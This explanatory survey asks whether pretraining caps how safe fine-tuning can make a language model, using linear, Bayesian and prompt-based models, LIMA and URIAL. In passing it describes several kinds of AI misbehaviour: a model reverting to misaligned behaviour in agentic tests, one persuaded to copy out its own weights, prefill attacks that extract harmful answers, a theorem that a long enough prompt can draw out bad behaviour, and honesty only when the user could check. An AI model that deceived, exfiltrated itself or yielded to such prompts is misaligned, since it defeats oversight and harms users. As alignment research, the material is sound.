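# Does pretraining limit how safe fine-tuning can make a language model?

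## The argument that pretraining limits alignment

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that were trained for a very long time on general text, a stage called pretraining, and then more briefly on examples of how an assistant should behave, which is called fine-tuning. Alignment means getting the model to behave as its developers intend, especially where bad behaviour would do serious harm. Most alignment work takes place during fine-tuning, and some researchers think this limits how safe the finished model can be. They argue that fine-tuning mostly selects among things the model has already learned, and that in situations fine-tuning did not cover, the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining.

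### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, developers gather trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other documents. They adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. This lowers the loss $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss has no term for good conduct, so it falls as much when the model predicts a swindler's letter well as when it predicts a nurse's. The result is a base model, which continues documents in the manner of whoever might have written them and does not reliably answer questions.

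Midtraining uses documents and the same loss as pretraining, but developers choose the documents more carefully. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family whose midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens was weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. A short stage on long documents followed.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The loss is again next-token prediction, though developers often compute it only on the response, not the user's prompt. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.27 million such examples, about 90,000 (4%) of them from safety datasets. Preference training comes next. Developers supply pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and training raises the probability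 of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The training stages differ greatly in size. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens for two open models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, treating long-document training as midtraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give figures in *Alignment Pretraining* for models with 6.9 billion weights that they trained from scratch for an experiment.

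| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion (96.8%) | 150 billion (2.4%) | 45 billion (0.7%) |
| SmolLM3 3B | 8 trillion (71%) | 3.2 trillion (28%) | 37.5 billion (0.3%) |
| Tice and colleagues' models | 500 billion (90%) | 50 billion (9%) | about 4 billion (0.7%), supervised fine-tuning only |

Token counts somewhat understate how much processor time the later stages take. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 47 days to produce the larger Olmo 3 base model and 9 more for the first round of post-training. They then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors. Based on the durations they report, that extension alone took roughly a tenth as much processor time as all the base training. Commercial laboratories seldom publish such figures, and their proportions may be quite different.

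### Representations and priors

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer using the surrounding text. These lists are the model's representation of its input. They encode features that help prediction, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a speaker is being sarcastic, or whether a request concerns something dangerous. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the representations in a transformer, the standard design for language models, in principle keep all the information in the input, so researchers usually study what is easy to extract from them. To refuse a request for help with a bomb while still helping with chemistry homework, a model needs some feature that distinguishes the two. If the model already learned that feature in pretraining, fine-tuning only has to connect it to a refusal.

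The pretraining prior is how a model tends to behave, because of pretraining, where later training did not determine its behaviour. Tice and colleagues use a narrower term, "alignment prior", for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant.

### The argument in four steps

Fine-tuning, in what follows, means any change to the weights after pretraining, reinforcement learning included. The argument then runs:

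1. Fine-tuning mostly reuses representations that pretraining built.
2. Where the fine-tuning data do not settle what to do, the model follows its pretraining prior.
3. Safety depends on cases that nobody trained on.
4. So alignment done only after pretraining has a ceiling.

The claim about reused representations is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly brings it out. The evidence is largely indirect. Researchers find that training on a little data, or changing a small number of weights, is often enough to adapt a model, and they infer that the necessary representations were already there. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small change can have large effects, as when a one-line edit alters what a program does everywhere. Even if fine-tuning mostly reuses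 existing representations, longer training could still build new ones.

The argument's central claim is that when fine-tuning examples don't settle how a model should behave, it follows its prior, meaning whatever it was already inclined to do. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. For example, a thousand transcripts in which an assistant tells users the truth fit both "be honest" and "be honest when the user could check". On this view, the model's prior determines which of the two it learns.

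Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes on its Alignment Science Blog what it believes is a real case of pretraining filling a gap in safety training. It considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour in test scenarios where the model acted as an agent with tools: the safety data was flawed, some other part of training generalised badly, or the safety training had gaps. It now holds the gaps largely responsible. The vast majority of the relevant data was ordinary chat without tools, and outside chat Claude was, in the company's words, "reverting to its pretraining prior". This step of the argument can fail if one of the explanations Anthropic ranked lower is correct. For example, a model may respond to an unfamiliar case with a habit it learned elsewhere in post-training rather than in pretraining.

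Seth Herd's *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) explains why safety depends on cases that nobody trained on, using an analogy from a laboratory that trained networks to recognise objects, including forks. If a network was trained on images of a fork from many angles, a test image from a new angle hardly differs from training. A new fork of similar design differs a little more. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, differs a lot, and the network will probably get it wrong. A fork with four tines is an in-between case for a network trained only on forks with three and five, because it is new but has training examples on both sides. How "out-of-distribution" a case is therefore depends on how much it differs from the training examples and in what direction.

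Herd places the decisions that matter most for safety at the far end of this scale. His examples include a user who argues persuasively that the model should copy its own weights out of the developer's control, and a model that realises it could steer the people around it towards a world most of them would prefer. For him, training a system as a chatbot and hoping the lessons carry over to such decisions is like the wooden fork. Developers can simulate these situations, but a capable model may be able to tell a simulation from the real thing.

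Herd does not conclude that later training is hopeless. He recommends adding a small proportion of much broader examples to it, which would leave fewer situations to the prior. He also recognizes that this could backfire. If a developer trains a model to seek success in everything and then adds a few examples in which it calls itself a humble helper, a model that reasons well might decide that those examples misdescribe its goals.

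The conclusion depends on two assumptions that the argument's steps do not establish. The first is that developers cannot close the gaps well enough with more or better fine-tuning data. The second is that the prior is bad in the cases that matter. Where a base model would behave decently, falling back on the prior does no harm, and the limit on safety may be too high to matter in practice.

A model can also acquire a bad prior from harmless documents. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and trained very small models on text about it. They counted as harmful only text that runs from a dangerous effect back to a drug that causes it, and for one model they removed all such text from pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused direct requests for harm, but the researchers could still extract harmful answers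 in 30.6% of attempts by writing the opening of its reply for it, and in 43.2% after further fine-tuning on harmless data. The model had evidently inferred the backward relation from the forward one. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Results from a toy world can't give rates for real assistants, but they show that the prior set by pretraining includes what a model infers from its documents as well as what they state.

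### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who say pretraining puts a ceiling on alignment may mean quite different limits. The division below into reach, generalisation and durability is for clarity and is not standard in the literature.

A limit of reach means that no feasible fine-tuning of a given base model will produce the desired behaviour. Similarly, a month of courtesy training will not enable a waiter who speaks no Korean to take an order in Korean. A single successful training run refutes such a claim for that behaviour and base model.

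If there is a limit of generalisation, pretraining determines what the model does on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. Similarly, a shop assistant may have learned the returns policy well, but when a customer has a problem the policy doesn't cover, she does what her upbringing or her last job taught her.

A limit on durability means that further training or unusual prompts easily undo the behavior fine-tuning produced. Similarly, someone who grew up driving on the left may drive on the right without mistakes for months, then drift back to the left after a week at home or in a moment of panic.

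A model can face one of these limits without the others. It might refuse every harmful request its developers thought of, go on refusing through later rounds of training, and still act badly the first time it controls a company's email. The four-step argument bears most directly on generalisation. It would establish a limit on reach only if "mostly reuses" were strengthened to "can only reuse". A limit on durability needs a further premise, that the old tendencies survive underneath the new ones and that the model can return to them more easily than it can leave them.

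### Who holds which view

Li and colleagues think alignment should be done partly in pretraining. They write that alignment done only in post-training may stay shallow and fragile, and that whatever a model generalises to "must ultimately be rooted in what the model internalizes during pretraining". Tice and colleagues object to treating the base model as fairly neutral material for later stages to shape, though they present changes to pretraining data as a complement to post-training, not a substitute. According to a related account, the persona selection model, post-training selects one character from the many that a base model can simulate.

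By contrast, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calls pretraining "a minority influence" on alignment in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to shape a model's values more as it takes a larger share of computing power. But it fears that this training will itself instil a drive for success and power.

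### What counts as fine-tuning

A developer can train a finished base model further on articles and stories about AI systems that behave well. The texts look like pretraining documents, the loss is the pretraining loss, and the training changes the prior in the sense that it changes what the model predicts an AI system will do. But it is also a later adjustment, because it happens after pretraining. When the documents are machine-written, the procedure is usually called synthetic document fine-tuning, a name that classifies it as fine-tuning.

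The two camps draw the line between pretraining and later training in different places. Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, captured most of the benefit, and they point out that developers can therefore apply the method to an existing base model. They still count this as alignment pretraining. In another experiment, Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents about Claude's conduct. AI Futures Project classes this as supervised fine-tuning and considers it a stronger intervention than leaving the same texts in the middle of a pretraining corpus. A success with documents could therefore count as evidence for either pretraining or later training, depending on which classification is used.

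Midtraining can also blur the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning by introducing some fine-tuning material before the base model is complete. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction examples and worked reasoning in their midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training.

If fine-tuning means any change to the weights after pretraining, then a method that trained on documents and reliably improved behaviour in unfamiliar cases would refute the claim that pretraining limits fine-tuning in general. It could still be true, more narrowly, that chat examples and preference pairs, in the quantities developers now use, leave the prior largely in place, while documents change it.

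## Three mathematical models of the limit

The argument's central claim is that a model keeps the behaviour it learned in pretraining wherever fine-tuning doesn't determine what it should do. This is exactly true of a model with two weights. A calculation with prior odds shows how much evidence it takes to overturn a tendency learned in pretraining. A theorem about prompts gives a reason to doubt that making bad behaviour rare also makes it hard to elicit.

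### A linear model

Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and predicts $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Pretraining sets the starting weights $w$. Fine-tuning uses a single example, the input $(1,1)$ with the target 3. Gradient descent lowers the squared error $(w \cdot x - 3)^2$ by moving the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The gradient is $2(w \cdot x - 3)\,x$, a multiple of the input $(1,1)$, so each step changes both weights by the same amount.

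If pretraining ended at $(1,0)$, the model initially predicts 1 on the training input. Fine-tuning raises each weight by 1 to reach the target, ending at $(2,1)$. If pretraining ended at $(0,1)$, fine-tuning ends at $(1,2)$. Both models now predict 3 on the training input, so there is no error left to correct and training longer on the same example would not change them. On the input $(1,-1)$, however, the first model still predicts 1 and the second still predicts $-1$, as they did before fine-tuning.

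The same holds for any number of weights and examples. Every step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to $w$, so the part of $w$ orthogonal to all of those inputs never moves. If $P$ is the projection onto the space the training inputs span, $w_0$ the pretrained weights and $w^*$ any weights that fit the data, training ends at

$$w_{\text{final}} = P w^* + (I - P)\, w_0 .$$

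The first term comes from fine-tuning and the second from pretraining. These weights are the closest to the pretrained ones of all the weights that fit the data.

One more example removes the dependence on pretraining. If the input $(1,-1)$ has the target 5, the weights must satisfy both $w_1 + w_2 = 3$ and $w_1 - w_2 = 5$. The only solution is $(4,-1)$, and gradient descent reaches it from either starting point. The linear model therefore supports a limit of generalisation but counts against a limit of reach. The limit of generalisation also shrinks with each example whose input is linearly independent of the earlier ones.

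How fast the error shrinks depends on the example. Suppose the second input were $(0.1,-0.1)$ with the target 0.5. The weights $(4,-1)$ are still the only solution, but the error in the direction $(1,-1)$ shrinks about a hundred times more slowly than the error in the direction $(1,1)$. A developer who stops training early will leave much of the pretrained value in place. Something similar could happen when fine-tuning data in principle determine a behaviour but give only a weak training signal for it.

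So far the model has had every feature it needs. Now suppose the input has three numbers and the pretrained representation keeps only the first two. The inputs $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ then have the same representation. If their targets are 3 and 5, the best prediction under squared error is 4 for both, and no amount of data will improve on it. This is a limit of reach, but it applies only if fine-tuning doesn't change the representation. It may also be rare in language models, where a needed distinction is more likely to be hard to extract from the representation than missing from it.

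### When fine-tuning changes the features

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the representation as well as the weights applied to it. In the example above, a lower layer could learn to pass on the third number, which would remove the limit of reach. But training the features creates a new problem, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed for image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They studied predictors of the form $v^\top Bx$, where the matrix $B$ turns an input into features and the "head" $v$ turns the features into a prediction. Full fine-tuning trains both $B$ and $v$, while linear probing trains only $v$.

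The difficulty appears even in a model with one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, which the head multiplies by $v$. The right answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has found an ideal feature, $b = (1,1)$. The only training input is $(1,0)$, with the target 2. Linear probing raises only $v$, to 2, and the model is then right on every input. Full fine-tuning that starts from $v = 0$ and takes very small steps raises $v$ and $b_1$ together, and it stops when their product reaches 2, at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. Nothing in the training data affects $b_2$, which is still 1, so on the input $(0,1)$ the model predicts about 1.25 instead of 2.

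Kumar and colleagues proved that, with good pretrained features and a head that starts at zero or random values, full fine-tuning has some error outside the span of the training data at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. They then tested real networks on pairs of datasets, for example training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracies over six familiar test sets and ten unfamiliar ones.

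| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on unfamiliar images only for the two datasets designed to resemble the training data closely. The combined method did best because the head was already nearly right when the features began to change, so the features changed much less.

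These results complicate the idea that a model falls back on its prior. On inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned networks did worse than their pretrained features allowed. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model behave worse in an unfamiliar situation that the base model would have handled decently. The results also show that pretraining alone does not determine out-of-distribution performance, since changing the fine-tuning procedure improved it by almost ten points with the same pretrained network and the same data.

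The theorem may not carry over fully to language models, for two reasons. First, its error comes largely from a new head that starts far from the right one, whereas developers usually keep a language model's output layer when they fine-tune it. Second, real networks fit the theory less closely than the linear model does. In the linear model, features in directions orthogonal to the training data don't move at all. But on one dataset of animal pictures, Kumar and colleagues found that the features of unfamiliar images moved 0.0167 units on average, compared with 0.0188 for familiar images.

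### Reusing features and learning new ones

How much a fine-tuned network depends on its pretrained features may itself depend on how large its weights were when training began. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked this out for diagonal linear networks. These are linear predictors in which each coefficient $\beta_i$ comes from multiplying weights in two layers. They proved that fine-tuning ends at the coefficients that fit the data with the lowest total penalty, and that the form of the penalty depends on the initial weights. It has three extreme forms:

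- $\sum_i \beta_i^2 / |\beta_i^{\text{PT}}|$, where $\beta_i^{\text{PT}}$ is the coefficient from pretraining. A feature that pretraining weighted ten times as heavily costs a tenth as much to use, so the network reuses old features.
- $\sum_i |\beta_i|$. Pretraining has no influence, and the network favours solutions with few active features, which in these networks is a sign that it is learning features for the new task.
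- $\sum_i \beta_i^2$. The network neither reuses pretrained features nor prefers a small set of new ones.

A fourth regime lies between these extremes, where the network reuses some pretrained features and learns some new ones. A network can't do both fully. Anguita and colleagues proved that a stronger preference for pretrained features means a weaker preference for sparse solutions. Making the initial weights smaller in the earlier layers than in the later ones shifts the balance towards learning new features. If the initial weights are very large in every layer, the outcome doesn't depend on pretraining.

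They tested the theory on a standard image network, pretraining it on 98 of the 100 classes in a dataset and fine-tuning it on the other two, using fifty random pairs. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved generalisation after fine-tuning, although the particular values did not always rank in the same order. They also tested the theory on small transformers that learned modular addition.

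The theory suggests that the influence of pretraining is not fixed. However, it may give little help to a developer who already has a base model, because two of its three settings are chosen at the start of pretraining, and only the scale of the output weights can still be chosen before fine-tuning. The theory also assumes that the network's output is reset to zero between the two stages. It describes what happens to inherited features, but does not directly cover inherited behaviour, such as a tendency to flatter users.

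A more pessimistic possibility is that pretraining did not retain the useful features. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that this can happen even when the pretraining data include the target task. In their example, there are two possible features. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ belong to the positive class, and $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ belong to the negative class. No straight line separates the classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies only the rarest input, and it needs only one of the two features to do this.

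Suppose that training tends to keep only features that reduce the error, a tendency called sparsity bias. A network that keeps only the first feature can later solve tasks that require separating one positive input from the two negative ones. It can't solve tasks that require separating one negative input from the two positive ones, because the negative input lies between them in that feature. Retraining the final layer won't restore the second feature. If the four inputs had appeared in different proportions during pretraining, the network might have kept the second feature instead of the first.

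This is the clearest mathematical case for a limit of reach, but it holds only if fine-tuning can't build the lost feature. Yang and colleagues assume that fine-tuned weights stay so close to the pretrained ones that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Training then only finds new coefficients for a fixed, though very large, set of features. As evidence they cite experiments on networks that had learned from images in which an irrelevant cue was 99% correlated with the label. After researchers retrained the final layer on balanced data, accuracy reached 94% on one dataset and 81% on another, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained on balanced data from the start. Because the researchers retrained only the final layer, we can't tell whether full fine-tuning would have closed these gaps.

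### Changes that fine-tuning cannot keep local

In the two-weight model, fine-tuning adds $(1,1)$ to the weights, so the prediction for any input changes by $x_1 + x_2$. The prediction for $(1,-1)$ stays the same, but the predictions for $(1,0)$ and $(5,2)$ rise by 1 and 7, though the developer trained on neither. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call such unintended changes spillover and prove a lower bound on them for nonlinear networks. They suggest spillover as a possible explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

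For each output on a fine-tuning example, there is a direction in the space of weights along which that output changes fastest. Together these directions span the "fine-tuning tangent space". When the weights move some distance within this space, the outputs on other inputs change too. The tangent-space overlap, $\gamma$, is the smallest such change per unit of distance, averaged over those other inputs as a root mean square. With $f_0$ for the model before fine-tuning and $f_1$ for the model after it, the bound is

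$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|f_1(x) - f_0(x)\|^2\big] \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

Here $r$ is the list of errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, $\sigma$ is the most that the outputs on those examples can change per unit of weight movement, and $c$ is a constant. To remove errors of size $\|r\|$, the weights must move at least a minimum distance, and if the overlap is not zero, that movement changes the outputs on other inputs. Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values is therefore not enough to prevent spillover. In experiments on linear and simple nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues found that the overlap predicted spillover, but the distance between inputs did not.

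The bound supports a limit of generalisation in which the pretrained weights determine which predictions change together, whereas in the first example pretraining determined which predictions stayed the same. The bound does not imply that the change is for the worse, and training on a few good examples might lead to good behaviour elsewhere.

The theorem covers squared error, few examples and small changes to the weights. As developers add examples, the tangent space includes more directions. Some of these may barely affect other inputs, and since $\gamma$ depends on the worst direction, the guarantee weakens. The assumption of small changes, which Yang and colleagues also make, is plausible for a few hundred examples but much less so for a model like Olmo 3, whose post-training included millions of examples and weeks of reinforcement learning.

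### A Bayesian model

A linear model has no natural way to express how strongly pretraining favours one disposition over another. Bayes' rule does. Take the two rules that fit a thousand truthful transcripts, "be honest" and "be honest when the user could check", and suppose that pretraining favours the second by 99 to 1. Training data $D$ then change the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{checkable only} \mid D)}{P(\text{always honest} \mid D)} = \frac{99}{1} \times \prod_i \frac{P(d_i \mid \text{checkable only})}{P(d_i \mid \text{always honest})} .$$

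If the user could have checked the answer in every transcript, both dispositions predict the data equally well, so each factor in the product is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many transcripts there are. If in three more transcripts the assistant tells the truth when the user could not have checked, and each is ten times as probable under consistent honesty, the odds become 99 to 1,000, or about 10 to 1 in favour of consistent honesty.

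The number of examples needed depends on how well each one distinguishes the dispositions. If each new transcript favoured consistent honesty by only 1%, it would take 462 to bring the odds to even. If each favoured it tenfold, six would cancel prior odds of a million to one. The Bayesian model thus supports a limit of generalisation where the data don't distinguish the dispositions, and a limit of reach only where the prior probability is exactly zero. It gives no special support to a limit of durability, because undoing the training takes as much evidence as the training did. Three equally strong examples in the other direction would restore the original odds of 99 to 1. Explaining elasticity, the idea that a fine-tuned model readily returns towards its pretrained behaviour, would need some further mechanism.

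*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training in much these terms. In this account, each training example is evidence about which of the base model's characters the assistant is. Training raises the weight of characters who would have given the example's response and lowers the weight of the others. Statements about the assistant can also serve as evidence. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The paper allows that post-training can also teach the assistant skills that no character had before, such as a developer's own syntax for using tools. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

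### Does gradient descent follow Bayes' rule?

Developers train models by gradient descent, so the Bayesian model is useful only if the two give similar results. Suppose a model's predictions are a mixture of the two dispositions, with a single trainable weight equal to the log-odds of consistent honesty. If honesty currently has probability $\pi$, and Bayes' rule would change it to $\rho$ after one example, a step of gradient descent changes the weight by the learning rate times $\rho - \pi$. In the case the ceiling argument needs, where both dispositions predict the example equally well, $\rho = \pi$, so neither gradient descent nor Bayes' rule changes the probability of honesty.

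Gradient descent and Bayes' rule differ in how far they move the log-odds of honesty. If $\pi = 0.01$ and an example favours honesty tenfold, then $\rho$ is about 0.092, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 raises the log-odds by 0.08, whereas Bayes' rule raises them by 2.3. Gradient descent can make up the difference by going over the same example repeatedly, whereas Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once. A real network also has no separate weight for honesty. Its weights serve many purposes, so training on an example that both dispositions predict equally well could still change the balance between them.

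Most research on the question concerns networks trained from random weights. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how likely stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step, was to arrive at a particular function. For a range of networks and datasets, the paper compared this probability with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the function, given that they fit the data. The posterior accounted for most of what SGD found, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

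Later work is more guarded. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call the literal claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false" for real networks. A version of gradient descent with added noise would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. They find a weaker claim about basins more reasonable. A basin is a region of weights from which training runs downhill to the same low-loss area. The chance of ending in that area may be proportional to the prior probability the basin contains, even if training does not sample fairly within it. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, similarly conclude that SGD settles into a modified posterior that depends on which nearby regions SGD can reach. By contrast, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*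 (2023) solves exactly a case in which SGD ends up confined to a line in the space of weights while the posterior spreads over the whole space, so either would be a very poor approximation of the other.

For fine-tuning, the main concern is probably which regions training can reach. According to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), gradient descent can diverge from the Bayesian posterior when training gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small step increases the loss. The close match between the two in that paper depended on discarding the runs that got stuck. Fine-tuning is a single run that starts where pretraining ended. A disposition with a fairly high prior probability might still be too far away for a short run to reach, while a less probable one is close by. The Bayesian model is therefore a better guide to which examples are informative than to how many a developer needs.

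Reinforcement learning has a Bayesian form when developers penalise the model for moving away from the starting model. They measure this movement by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability the starting model gives to answer $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\tau}$. The starting model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence, and finds that sampling several answers and keeping the best comes close to it. The starting model helps to set this maximum, but developers can raise it by weakening the penalty.

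### Behaviour Expectation Bounds

Prompts can also shift the odds between dispositions, with no change to the weights. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, built a theory on this idea, which they call Behaviour Expectation Bounds. They choose a behaviour, such as politeness, and suppose that every sentence has a true score for it between $-1$ and $+1$. A model's behaviour is then the expected score of the next sentence it produces. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

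$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ ,$$

where $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with the prompt as the evidence.

The theorem has two main conditions. The ill-behaved component must have an expected score of at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with tangent-space overlap). And the two components must remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the ill-behaved component raises its log-odds by more than $\beta$ on average. Then, for any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences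 need be no more than about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right) .$$

The bad component's weight $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm. If safety training cuts it ten-thousandfold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, $\log(1/\alpha)$ only triples, from 4.6 to 13.8. The other terms stay the same, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the full length slightly more than doubles, from $8.3/\beta$ to $17.5/\beta$. Sampling $n$ answers and showing the user only the best adds only $\log n$ inside the brackets, or 6.9 for a thousand answers.

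The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but it doesn't give the probability that an ordinary user would write one. A fine-tuned model could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still behave well in all the conversations it actually has. The theorem therefore supports a limit on how well safe behaviour holds up against unusual prompts, and it doesn't address further training.

The result also does not establish that pretraining causes the limit, because it holds wherever the ill-behaved component came from. To conclude that pretraining sets the limit, one must also assume that pretraining creates such a component and that later training can shrink it but not remove it. Wolf and colleagues point out that web text contains plenty of bad behaviour for a model to learn. Filtering the text might not be enough to bring $\alpha$ to zero, since Li and colleagues' small models inferred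 harmful relations from text that did not state them.

Treating the model's distribution as a mixture is a weak assumption, since one can write any distribution as a mixture in many ways. The condition most likely to fail in real networks is that the bad component stays bad after every prompt. Safety training might teach a model to recover, so that it tends to return to good behaviour after any amount of bad text. Such a model would still give every bad sentence some small probability, as language models do, but the theorem would not apply because the model would contain no persistently bad component for a prompt to bring out.

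Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Meta's open Llama 2 models. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so they used a model separately fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. The 13-billion-weight chat model shifted towards bad behaviour at roughly the rate the theory predicts, and they estimated $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ at about three sentences. This shows that the formula can describe a real model's responses. It is weaker evidence that the model contains a component like the stand-in, because the stand-in had extra training to behave badly.

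Wolf and colleagues also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times as large in the chat model as in the base model. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer (lower $\alpha$) but also easier for a prompt to single out (higher $\beta$). If $\beta$ rises fivefold, $\alpha$ has to fall from one in a hundred to one in ten billion to keep $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ the same. They recommend methods that control the model while it is running. Their theorem does not cover these methods because it concerns a model with fixed weights that only a prompt can influence.

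## How little information adapts a pretrained model

The first step of the ceiling argument is that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built. Researchers have tested this by measuring how little they need to add to a base model before it behaves like an assistant. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis. In that paper's version, alignment adds almost no knowledge or capabilities and mainly teaches the model which format to use with users, so a small set of examples should be enough.

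"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The resulting model, also called LIMA, had no preference training or reinforcement learning.

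Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied prompts and better responses improved the results, but adding more examples of the same kind did little.

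This was a striking result for so little data, but a preference test can't separate what a model knows from how it presents it. The test is good at detecting the change of style that the hypothesis predicts, but it can easily miss a missing skill.

### Replacing fine-tuning with a prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) adapted pretrained models without fine-tuning, by placing a fixed text of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL, before each user's question. The text described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gave three sample exchanges. In one, the user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to deal with the situation. GPT-4 graded responses to 800 ordinary prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the safety of responses to 200 harmful prompts.

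| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B base, simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL with one example | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

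The only example in the one-example version was about renewable energy, so a general description of a harmless assistant was apparently enough to raise the larger base model's safety score from 1.50 to 4.88. The model must already have been fairly good at predicting how such an assistant would respond to a harmful request. The prompted base models remained weak at coding and mathematics.

Lin and colleagues also compared base and chat models token by token. They had a Llama 2 chat model write a response, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in it. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or the beginnings of refusals and warnings.

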